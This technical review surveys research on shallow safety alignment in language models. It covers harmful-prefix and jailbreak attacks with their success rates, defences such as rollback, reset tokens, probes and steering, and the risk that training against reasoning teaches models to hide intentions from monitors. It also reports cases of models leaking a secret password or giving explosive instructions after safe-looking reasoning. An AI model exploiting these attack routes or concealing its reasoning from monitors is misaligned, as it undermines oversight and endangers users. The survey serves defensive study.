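In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured where in an answer safety training takes effect. They had a version of GPT-3.5 without working safeguards answer the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI set. They then ran the original Llama-2-7B and its safety-trained chat version over these answers, and compared the models' next-token distributions at every position using the KL divergence. They did the same with Gemma-7B. In both pairs, the distributions differed strongly at the first few tokens and much less after that.

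The chat version of Llama-2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests. Such openings can prevent many harmful answers even in a model without safety training. The original Llama-2, which had no such training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product, so training can make it tiny by changing one factor:

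$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\;P(h_2\dots h_n\mid x,h_1).$$

Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.7 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The full answer now has a probability of less than 0.1%, but if the first token appears anyway, the rest still follows nine times out of ten. Qi and colleagues think ordinary training produces this pattern because it contains almost no harmful beginnings. People who write example answers don't start helping with a harmful request and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

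In one test, a chat model had to continue from the first tokens of a harmful answer. Its rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to 42.1% after five such tokens and to 57.0% after 40.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Further training on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's harmful rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. Strongly penalising changes to the first five tokens during that training, and only weakly penalising changes to later tokens, limited the rate to 4.6%.

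### Training on recoveries

Qi and colleagues then trained the chat model to recover, using examples that each contain a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and a refusal that abruptly interrupts it. For a request about burglary, the answer might read "Step 1: Find out when the owners I cannot fulfill your request." Ordinary training data lacks such examples because nobody would write this way naturally.

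The training used 256 of these examples. Half the time there was no harmful beginning, and otherwise it had a random length of 1 to 100 tokens. The training rewarded only the refusal, so it did not make the harmful beginning more likely. The training data also included harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep its other behaviour the same.

| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
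|---|---|---|
| Harmful beginning of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful beginning of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG attack, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG attack, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness. In a comparison with an older reference model, its share of wins fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

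The largest gains are on harmful beginnings of up to 40 tokens, well within the range of lengths the model had trained on. Almost one in five attacks still worked when they used GCG, an automated search for prompts that break a model's safety training.

Later methods try to make training affect tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with the paper's staged training. The unsafe answers came from the same distribution as the training data, so these results provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

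### Longer beginnings and newer models

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested harmful beginnings of up to 2,500 tokens. They trained a GPT model to give harmful answers, cut these off at various points, and had other models continue them. The full answers averaged over 3,500 tokens. A model counted as recovering if its next 50 tokens included a refusal phrase such as "I cannot".

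Few models recovered after a harmful beginning. On AdvBench requests, a beginning of 25 tokens lowered refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% for most models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly as the beginning got longer, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. The measure is also crude because it relies on set refusal phrases. It misses a model that returns to harmless text without using one, and it counts a model as refusing if it says "I cannot" and then continues the harmful text.

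Recovery training in the style of Qi and colleagues delayed failure but did not prevent it. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B still refused about 56% of the time with this training, averaged over four sets of requests, compared with under 1% without it. But only 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions reduced its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on the shallowness of safety training. Special tokens mark the start of a chat model's answer, and the model has learned to refuse right after them. At regular intervals, the program copies the unfinished answer, adds those tokens to the end of the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model refuses, the program stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original answer continues.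 This raised the refusal rate at 500 tokens to about 87% on Gemma-2-9B and to over 95% on Claude Sonnet 4.

A second version skips the writing and applies a linear probe to the hidden states at the inserted tokens. It caught nearly 100% of harmful continuations at every depth tested and flagged 0.4% of the harmless XSTest requests on Gemma. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, however long the text. The probe could detect harmful text even in the hidden states of DeepSeek's model, which seldom refused when given the chance to write. The hidden states therefore still encode that the text is harmful after a harmful beginning, although ordinary generation makes little use of this information.

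With the probe, four older jailbreak methods succeeded against Gemma 2% of the time, down from over 50%. None of the four targets the probe.

### Controlling the first tokens

If safety depends heavily on the opening of a response, a program can try to control the opening directly. SafeDecoding does this by using a second, specially trained model to favour the tokens of a safety warning.

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, by Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, goes further and supplies the first words of the answer. For each prompt, the method computes two gradients, which show how the model's parameters would have to change to make "Sure" or "Sorry" a more likely reply. It compares both with the gradients of known unsafe prompts. If both are similar enough, it starts the answer with one or two refusal tokens, such as "Sorry, I can't", and the model writes the rest. Calibration takes only 20 example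 prompts, and the check adds roughly 15 milliseconds before the first token.

The method guarantees that the response to a flagged prompt starts with a refusal token, whatever the sampling settings. This guarantee doesn't cover later sentences or prompts that the method fails to flag.

| Test set | Method | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | SafeDecoding | 7.4% | 62.9% |
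| ToxicChat | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 27.3% | 2.5% |
| XSTest | SafeDecoding | 0.0% | 45.1% |
| XSTest | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 9.0% | 3.3% |

The attack success rates come from searching the answers for refusal phrases, so an answer that starts with a preset "Sorry, I can't" counts as a refusal even if harmful instructions follow. In effect, the 27.3% is the share of unsafe prompts that the detector missed, and the test does not measure what followed the preset opening in flagged answers.

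A refusal is not always final. *Root Defence Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2024) describes models that refused first and answered afterwards. In Qi and colleagues' test of the original Llama-2, 14.4% of answers were harmful even though they began with "I apologize".

### Choosing a safer token at every step

Zeng and colleagues extend the control to the whole answer. At each step, their program takes the model's most probable next tokens, predicts the hidden state each would lead to, and scores those states with a small classifier. It writes the token with the safest score and does not delete any text.

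The classifier learned from the hidden states of just 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Zeng and colleagues found that it was poor at classifying single tokens as safe or unsafe but could still rank them, which is enough to choose between candidates. In their example, an answer that begins "The best way of stealing a car is" continues with "not advisable".

On Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training, compliance with harmful requests fell from 42.3% to 5.3%, and refusals on XSTest fell from 4% to zero. SafeDecoding reduced compliance to 7.0% on the same model but refused 64% of the XSTest requests. A small added network speeds up generation by predicting the hidden states, and with it the defended models generated text about twice as fast as the undefended ones. Without it, they ran at about half the undefended speed or slightly more.

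The three harmful test sets contain direct requests and no jailbreaks. The method also needs a safe token among the candidates. After a long harmful beginning, the most probable tokens may all continue the harm, and the program then picks the least bad one. If all the candidates begin a refusal, the program refuses even a harmless request.

### Rollback with a self-critique

Rollback removes the harmful text instead of trying to steer away from it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, describe a system that works as follows with a buffer of 40 tokens:

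1. The model writes, and the program holds back the latest 40 tokens. The reader sees only what came before them.
2. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model judges the request and everything written so far.
3. If the guard model finds the text unsafe, the program deletes the 40 tokens in the buffer and restores the language model's internal state to the earlier point.
4. The program shows the model the request and the rejected text, and asks for a brief self-criticism that starts "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized".
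5. It puts this criticism in the empty buffer, and the model continues from there until the buffer is full.
6. The guard model checks again. After five failed attempts, the program lets the answer go on.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on requests from the BeaverTails dataset. GPT-4o rated quality by comparing each answer with one that GPT-4o had written. The wait is the average number of tokens the model writes while the reader sees nothing new. The table also includes contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores of an unsafe model, much as SafeInfer does.

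| Method | Harmful answers | Quality | Wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.28% | | |
| Contrastive decoding throughout | 6.55% | near 0 | |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.6 | 57.7 |
| Rollback, then an ordinary retry | 10.06% | 58.3 | 66.2 |
| Rollback, then the apology phrase alone | 6.09% | 55.2 | 54.2 |
| Rollback, then a self-critique | 4.53% | 56.0 | 57.1 |

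Contrastive decoding ruined the answers when it ran constantly, but not when it ran only after a rollback. The clearest benefit of rollback may be that it limits contrastive decoding to those cases and leaves harmless answers unchanged. Readers of harmless answers still wait for the first 40 tokens. The average of 57.1 equals 0.43 retries per answer.

The self-critique stays in the text of Hu and colleagues' sample answers, although they call the process invisible to the user. One answer, to a question about finding out where somebody lives, contains three apologies. In another example, a user asks how people fake car accidents to extort drivers. The model begins to explain, apologises, and gives advice on avoiding such scams instead. That may be a better answer for most people, though a driver or a journalist could reasonably ask how the scam works.

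As with InferenceGuard, one model both guided the method and judged the results. The remaining 4.53% are therefore mostly answers that the classifier can recognise as harmful, but either the retries failed to repair them or it recognised them only after the text had left the buffer. Hu and colleagues tested one model on one dataset, and acknowledge that an attack that evades the guard model would never trigger a rollback.

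### Training a model to reset itself

A model can also learn to trigger the rollback itself. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, add a special reset token to the vocabulary. When the model writes this token, the software shows the user only the text that follows it. The discarded text stays in the model's context, which may help the model avoid repeating the mistake.

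Training has two stages. In the first, the model sees harmful requests, each followed by the beginning of an unsafe answer, and learns to continue with the reset token and a safe answer. In the second, it learns from pairs of answers to prefer resetting after an unsafe beginning over finishing the unsafe answer, and finishing a safe answer over resetting it and writing an unsafe one. Llama-3-8B reset in only 0.2% of safety tests after the first stage alone, and in 49.9% after the second.

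On 1,033 harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma-2-2B. The reset rate was near 50%, far above the 5.2% of requests that would have drawn unsafe answers from Llama, and the researchers confirm that some resets follow safe text. Users waited about a second longer for the first useful token on the harmful requests, but the models almost never reset on ordinary ones.

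The researchers also ran an adaptive attack, designed to prevent the reset.

| Attack | Llama, ordinary training | Llama with reset | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful beginning | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 77.0% | 32.0% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |
| Adaptive attack | 73.0% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 27.5% |

As with recovery training, the model handles a harmful beginning well but an unusual prompt much less well. AutoDAN, an existing attack, was more effective than the adaptive attack built for the purpose, so the figures for the adaptive attack are not a worst case. Zhang, Chi and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN's prompts are unlike anything in the training data, and conclude that none of their models is adequately robust.

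A full reset discards all of a long document even if only one sentence is faulty. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) instead trains models to go back to any point in the text and replace the faulty part. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model writes one token that names the type of violation and another that specifies how far back the software should cut, so it does not have to write out the faulty segment again.

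### When another try helps

Rollback rests on the hope that the next continuation will be better. If the prefix that remains has success probability $s$, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries is safe is

$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

With a good prefix ($s=0.5$), five tries give a 97% chance of at least one success. With a bad prefix ($s=0.01$), five tries give a 5% chance, and even 28 tries give only 25%. Reaching 99% takes 7 tries with the good prefix and 459 with the bad one.

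CARE's results are consistent with this. Ordinary retries reduced the share of harmful answers only from 12.28% to 10.06%. If every harmful answer had the same chance of repair on each of five tries, that chance would be about 4%. The same calculation for the self-critique gives 18%. These figures are rough because an answer can trigger several rollbacks, but they suggest that most of the gain came from changing the prefix and little from trying again.

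Retrying more often also stopped helping. When Hu and colleagues raised the limit from 1 to 28 retries with a buffer of 20 tokens, the harmful rate levelled off at around 4.5%. A mixture of good and bad prefixes would produce such a plateau. For example, if 60 flagged answers have $s=0.5$ and another 40 have $s=0.01$, five tries would leave about two of the first group and 38 of the second unrepaired. Further tries would repair the second group very slowly.

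A larger buffer worked better because it cuts further back and leaves less harmful text, bringing the rate down to about 1% at a wait of 120 tokens. If the harm began 60 tokens before the flag and the buffer holds 40, then 20 harmful tokens stay in the prefix and on the reader's screen. Qi and colleagues found that five can be enough to keep a model producing harmful text. Under a hostile prompt, even deleting the whole answer may not be enough, because the prompt remains and may itself leave $s$ close to zero. InferenceGuard's search has the same weakness.

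All this assumes that the checker is always right. Suppose instead that the program uses the imperfect checker from the first section, which passes every harmless text and 5% of harmful ones, and stops at the first continuation the checker accepts.

| Prefix | Tries | Safe text accepted | Harmful text accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, $s=0.5$ | 1 | 50.0% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
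| Good, $s=0.5$ | 5 | 92.9% | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| Bad, $s=0.01$ | 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 94.1% |
| Bad, $s=0.01$ | 5 | 4.4% | 22.0% | 73.6% |
| Bad, $s=0.01$ | 28 | 13.8% | 68.3% | 17.9% |

Retrying mostly finds safe text after a good prefix, but after a harmful one it mostly finds unsafe text that the checker wrongly passes, and more retries find more of it, as in safety hacking. A low retry limit is therefore safer under hostile prompts, provided the program refuses when it reaches the limit. CARE instead continues the answer after its last failed try, and Hu and colleagues suggest a fixed refusal at that point as a possible improvement.

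## Constraints on reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. They break the problem into steps, try out ideas and correct themselves. Special tokens mark where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. The reasoning is part of the prefix for every token of the answer, so harmful material in it can affect the answer much as a harmful opening in the answer itself does.

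A constraint can apply to the reasoning, the answer or both, which determines what counts as a violation. Suppose a model plans a burglary in its reasoning and then refuses to help. This output satisfies a constraint on the answer alone, but if the constraint also covers the reasoning, the model violated it before refusing.

### Four combinations of reasoning and answer

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, call unsafe reasoning before a safe answer a "leak" and safe reasoning before an unsafe answer an "escape". How much each combination matters depends on who or what uses the reasoning.

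| Reasoning | Answer | Reader sees the reasoning | Reasoning stays hidden | Model takes actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Unsafe | Safe (leak) | Harmful text reaches the reader | Harm only if the text gets out | Model considers a harmful action but does not take it |
| Safe | Unsafe (escape) | Harmful answer reaches the reader | Harmful answer reaches the reader | Harmful action without warning |
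| Unsafe | Unsafe | Both texts do harm | Harmful answer, but a monitor has a warning | Harmful action, but a monitor has a warning |

The technical report *K2-V2* (2025) describes a test in which the K2-V2 model had to keep a password secret from anyone who didn't already know it. While checking a user's guess, the model sometimes wrote the real password in its reasoning, although its final answer was correct. Several proprietary models had similar problems.

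Li, Hou and colleagues give an example of an escape. A user asked GLM-Z1-9B for recipes that could exist in the video game Half-Life 2. The model reasoned about the game's setting and possible categories of recipe, but its answer included instructions for making explosives.

Hiding the reasoning from users makes leaks less harmful but doesn't remove the risk. The text may remain in logs or go to another program, and some users try to extract it, so Anthropic uses classifiers to block these attempts. For a system that acts on its own, escapes are more dangerous than leaks because a supervisor who reads only the reasoning sees no reason to step in.

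### How often the two come apart

Li, Hou and colleagues tested 15 models, each on about 41,000 prompts from seven public collections. Two language models scored every reasoning text and every answer from 1 to 5 on twenty kinds of harm, such as physical harm and misinformation. A text counted as unsafe if its average score on any kind of harm was 4 or more. The table gives the rates for six of the models.

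| Model | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| Gemini-Pro-3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |

Leaks were more common than escapes in nine of the 15 models, and less common in the other six. In every model, the reasoning had a higher average harm score than the answers, but by at most 0.03 points. Both judges were also among the tested models, so they scored some of their own texts. On a sample of 80, the judges' scores agreed with people's scores at least as well as people's scores agreed with each other.

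These rates are shares of all prompts, and most prompts led to little harm of any kind. When a model's reasoning is harmful, a safe answer may rarely follow. On 2,000 further prompts from the same collections, the smallest DeepSeek model wrote unsafe reasoning 551 times. If its leak rate of 1.57% also applied there, a safe answer followed only about 31 of those times, or one in eighteen. The same estimate gives about one in twenty for two other small open models. The share is probably higher for models with stronger safety training, since they refuse more often.

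This fits the 2025 studies that *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys. Those studies found that reasoning was safe less often than the final answer, and that unsafe reasoning was the main cause of unsafe answers.

A program that enforces a constraint on reasoning also needs a checker that can judge that reasoning. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 safety classifiers on 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and answer. Three language models had labelled each part by majority vote, and they marked 46% of the reasoning texts and 45% of the answers as unsafe. These shares are high partly because two of the four models that wrote the texts had been edited to suppress refusals.

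Fourteen of the 18 classifiers did best on prompts, less well on answers and worst on reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 83.6 on answers and 75.7 on reasoning, and WildGuard scored 69.9 and 59.6. The best classifier on reasoning, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 86.1 on answers and 84.3 on reasoning. Reasoning is probably harder to classify partly because a model may describe a harmful idea in order to reject it, and a classifier has to distinguish this from a plan to carry it out.

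The classifiers were much worse at finding the passage that justified their classification. The best scored only 14.9 out of 100 for overlap with the labelled evidence in the reasoning. A program could therefore use such a classifier to reject a whole reasoning text, but could hardly rely on it to remove only the harmful part.

### Safe reasoning before a risky answer

A single sampled answer doesn't show how likely a violation was. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore used BEAVER, which searches a model's most probable answers to put guaranteed bounds on the chance of a violation. Their 10 prompts per task included adversarial instructions. For each prompt, they sampled 50 reasoning texts from two models and examined the answers that could follow each text.

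For the toxicity task, reasoning counted as safe if it ended in a decision to refuse. For the coding task, it counted as safe if the last piece of code drafted in it passed the security checker. An answer was certified as risky if the chance of a violation was above 10%.

| Task | Model | Safe reasoning texts | Followed by a risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
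| Toxicity | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| Secure code | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Secure code | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 164 | 80 (49%) |

The 5.8% is the share of reasoning texts deciding to refuse after which the chance of a toxic answer was above 10%, so the share of answers that were actually toxic could be higher or lower. A decision to refuse was still a useful sign, since without one the answer was risky after 58% of the DeepSeek model's reasoning texts and 51% of the Qwen model's.

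Among the answers that followed a decision to refuse, BEAVER certified 45 of the DeepSeek model's 103 as safe and only one of the Qwen model's 301. Most cases stayed undecided because a refusal can be worded in many ways, each too improbable on its own for the search to examine.

In the coding cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the code in the reasoning stopped before the insecure line, which the answer then supplied. The draft passed the security check because it was incomplete, not because the model had settled on a secure solution and later abandoned it. The coding results are therefore less bad than they look, but a monitor reading the reasoning would still have missed the problem.

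### How much the reasoning influences the answer

Constraining the reasoning can make answers safer only if the answers depend on it. Wadhwa and colleagues found that answers often do depend on the reasoning. With the DeepSeek model, seven of the ten toxicity prompts and nine of the ten coding prompts led to a risky answer after some reasoning texts and a safe answer after others. For such prompts, a program might avoid a violation by choosing or editing the reasoning. The Qwen model's answers depended less on the reasoning, since only five coding prompts and no toxicity prompts led to both risky and safe answers.

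Another test is to switch the reasoning off. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) did this with three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. Reasoning raised the share of harmful answers in all three.

| Model size | Harmful answers without reasoning | Harmful answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 35.4% | 41.4% |
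| 14 billion | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| 32 billion | 30.9% | 41.5% |

*SafeRBench* (2025) made a similar comparison and found that reasoning increased the risk for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion), but made mid-sized models safer. The two papers' results for mid-sized models seem to conflict, possibly because of differences in their prompts or judges. Together, they give no simple rule for whether reasoning makes a model safer.

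*RAPO* (2026) offers an explanation for why safe reasoning sometimes fails. The paper treats this reasoning as a series of pairs of an idea and a judgement, such as "Making a bomb is a harmful task". Each judgement becomes part of the prefix and makes a refusal more likely. When a prompt is complicated, the model may write at length about its details but make few such judgements, and their effect can be too weak to produce a refusal.

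The outcome may also be partly settled before the reasoning starts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared hidden states from reasoning that ended in refusal with those from reasoning that ended in compliance, measuring the distance between the two groups' averages relative to the spread within each group. In every model it examined, the groups were easiest to separate at the first reasoning token, hard to separate in the middle, and easier again near the end. A probe that predicts refusal from these states should therefore work best at the start and end of the reasoning, although a leak can happen anywhere in between.

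### Editing the reasoning during generation

A program can write the replacement itself instead of letting the model try again, as in rollback. *Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) does this with rules that a domain expert can write and inspect.

A program checks the reasoning as the model generates it. If a passage breaks a rule, the program can replace the passage, have the model regenerate it, or insert words that the rule requires. The model then continues from the edited text. Suppose a medical protocol requires a hearing test before any diagnosis, and the model writes "This is probably earwax, so no test is needed." The program could replace the second half with "but a hearing test must come first". Masking tokens that violate a grammar would not help here, because both versions are well formed.

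Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia tested the method on pairs of medical cases generated from templates. In each pair, one case described sudden sensorineural hearing loss, which the protocol was meant to catch, and the other described a contrasting condition. They measured how often the model's output complied with the protocol.

| Method | Sudden hearing loss | Contrasting condition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
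| No reasoning prompt | 54.5% | 1.6% | 28.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25.1% | 58.9% | 42.0% |
| Reasoning with edits | 83.5% | 77.9% | 80.7% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the average but made the model miss more cases of the urgent condition. Editing the reasoning improved both the average and the detection of that condition. However, the edits are specific to this task, since their rules encode the protocol that the test measures. Another disease would need new rules, and harmful requests are far more varied than cases built from a template. The result shows that changing a few sentences of reasoning can strongly affect the answer, but it is only indirect evidence about harm avoidance.

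A reminder to consider safety needs fewer specific rules. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) proposes a reminder based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. To decide what the reminder should do and when it should appear, the paper sorts segments of reasoning into four kinds: questions about whether the request is acceptable, harmful content, statements saying the model should refuse, and neutral information. It then examines which kind usually comes just before the first statement of refusal. Unlike a replacement, a reminder does not remove harmful text the model has already written.

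### Steering before the reasoning starts

Li, Hou and colleagues change the hidden state instead of the text. For each of twenty kinds of harm, they compute a direction from the average safe and unsafe hidden states, as in activation addition. After the model processes the prompt, the program adds only the directions for kinds of harm where the hidden state is clearly closer to the unsafe average than to the safe one.

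In a small test on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this selection reduced the unsafe rate from 60% to 15%, while adding all twenty directions every time reduced it only to 55%.

The main test used 2,000 prompts from the original collections and 2,000 from new ones. The last column gives the smallest number of escapes possible given the other two columns. For example, if 161 answers are unsafe but only 54 reasoning texts are, at least 107 unsafe answers must have followed safe reasoning.

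| Model and prompts | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe answers | Escapes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, original sources | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 | 36 → 99 |
| DeepSeek 7B, original sources | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 | 6 → 6 |
| MiMo-7B, original sources | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 | 0 → 107 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, new sources | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 | 89 → 184 |
| DeepSeek 7B, new sources | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 | 34 → 0 |
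| MiMo-7B, new sources | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 | 0 → 43 |

Steering made both the reasoning and the answers safer in every row. It worked best on the larger DeepSeek model, which kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three tests of general ability. On MiMo with the original sources, unsafe reasoning fell by 77% but unsafe answers fell by only 24%, so someone who judged the steered model by its reasoning would have greatly overestimated how safe its answers were. MiMo's escape rate in the main study was 0.36%, or about seven in 2,000 prompts, so 107 would be a large increase.

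### Training on corrected reasoning

Training can teach a model to reason safely, so that no program has to intervene. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes three faults that such training might correct. The reasoning may fail to identify a request as harmful. It may identify the harm but then waver or add harmful details, which the paper calls overthinking. Or it may reach a safe conclusion that the answer then contradicts. Training on better examples of reasoning addresses the first two faults directly, but the third occurs between the reasoning and the answer.

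*SafeChain* (2025) trained two reasoning models on examples with safe reasoning. Both became safer and kept their performance in mathematics and coding. They became even safer when trained instead on a comparison set, WJ-40K, with answers from the older model GPT-3.5. The paper attributes this to GPT-3.5's strict moderation. Training on safe reasoning is therefore not necessarily the most effective way to get safe answers.

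*RAPO* instead uses preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two outputs, to keep reasoning safe on complicated prompts. Another option is to shorten the reasoning. *SafeChain* found that the length of the reasoning affects safety, and the survey mentioned above describes work in which forcing a model to write less made its answers less harmful.

### Whether to constrain the reasoning at all

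Li, Hou and colleagues argue that developers should control harmful content in the reasoning itself, because a safe answer doesn't help if the harmful text is already on a screen, in a log or in another program's input. Methods that train models on safe reasoning also aim to make the answer safer.

The main objection to these constraints is that they can remove evidence about what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat than if it leaves this out. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to omit the objectionable part and still behave the same way.

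OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and graders score its attempts. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of their reasoning. Separate live monitors should still look for harmful actions.

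Training against harmful reasoning can make the reasoning look clean without making the answers safer. Suppose a model's reasoning is openly harmful for 20% of requests, and that 90% of the answers after harmful reasoning are harmful, compared with 1% after clean reasoning. If training makes half of the harmful reasoning look clean without changing any answers, the rate of openly harmful reasoning falls from 20% to 10%, but the share of harmful answers after clean-looking reasoning rises from 1% to 10.9%. A monitor that flags only openly harmful reasoning would then miss far more harmful answers than before.

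The objection applies less to methods that work only during generation, because they don't change the model's weights and so can't teach it to conceal anything. They can still make the reasoning less informative, as the results for MiMo suggest. A developer who edits the text can limit this loss by saving the original passage along with its replacement, but this isn't possible with steering because the model never writes an original passage.

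Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, even without such pressure. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia cite several studies in which models' explanations justified answers after the fact and did not reflect how the models had reached them. Li, Hou and colleagues limit their claims to the visible text, which may not match the model's internal computation. If the reasoning was already a poor guide, constraining it loses less information, but developers would need to measure this for each model. OpenAI measures it during training and again before deployment.

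The two positions conflict less than they seem, because the harms they address mostly arise at different stages. During reinforcement learning, no outside reader sees the reasoning, so a leak does little damage and a truthful record is very valuable. OpenAI's guidelines cover only this stage. Once a product shows its reasoning to users, leaks matter more, but a developer can filter the displayed copy and give the unfiltered text to a monitor. A training penalty changes the reasoning itself, so no unaltered version is left for the monitor.

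## Measuring how often a constraint holds

Most of the rates in the previous sections come from sampling. Researchers generate a few hundred or a few thousand answers, run the checker on each, and count the violations. This works for common violations, but a product that handles millions of requests can produce violations too rare to appear in a sample that small.

### What a clean sample rules out

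If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance that 300 independent answers contain no violations is $(1-p)^{300}$. At a rate of 1%, that chance is 4.9%, so finding no violations in 300 answers rules out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no violations, the highest rate not ruled out at this confidence level is three divided by the number of answers. Ruling out rates above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 answers with no violations.

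Even a low violation rate matters when people can keep trying. If a model violates a constraint in 0.1% of its answers, a test of 300 answers has a 74% chance of finding no violations, but 1,000 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

If the 300 answers respond to different prompts, the limit of 1% applies to the average failure rate over all prompts of that kind, not to each prompt. An average of 1% could mean that every prompt fails once in a hundred tries or that one prompt in a hundred always fails. A prompt that always fails is far more useful to an attacker, who can find it once and share it.

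### Forecasting failures too rare to see

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small test by measuring a probability for each prompt instead of recording a yes or no. This elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled answer to the prompt shows the unwanted behaviour, which equals one minus the prompt's success probability.

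If $n$ prompts have elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. With 100,000 prompts at one in 100,000 each, it is 63%.

Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a small test will probably not include the worst ones. The forecast therefore extrapolates from the worst prompts in the test. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for large $n$

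$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-\gamma},$$

where $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate both from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and under the formula each further factor of ten in rarity multiplies it by two-thirds again. One prompt in 10,000 should then reach $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%.

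Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time.

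Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single run of the model to compute but misses every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues also checked them only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, while a large product may receive billions of requests.

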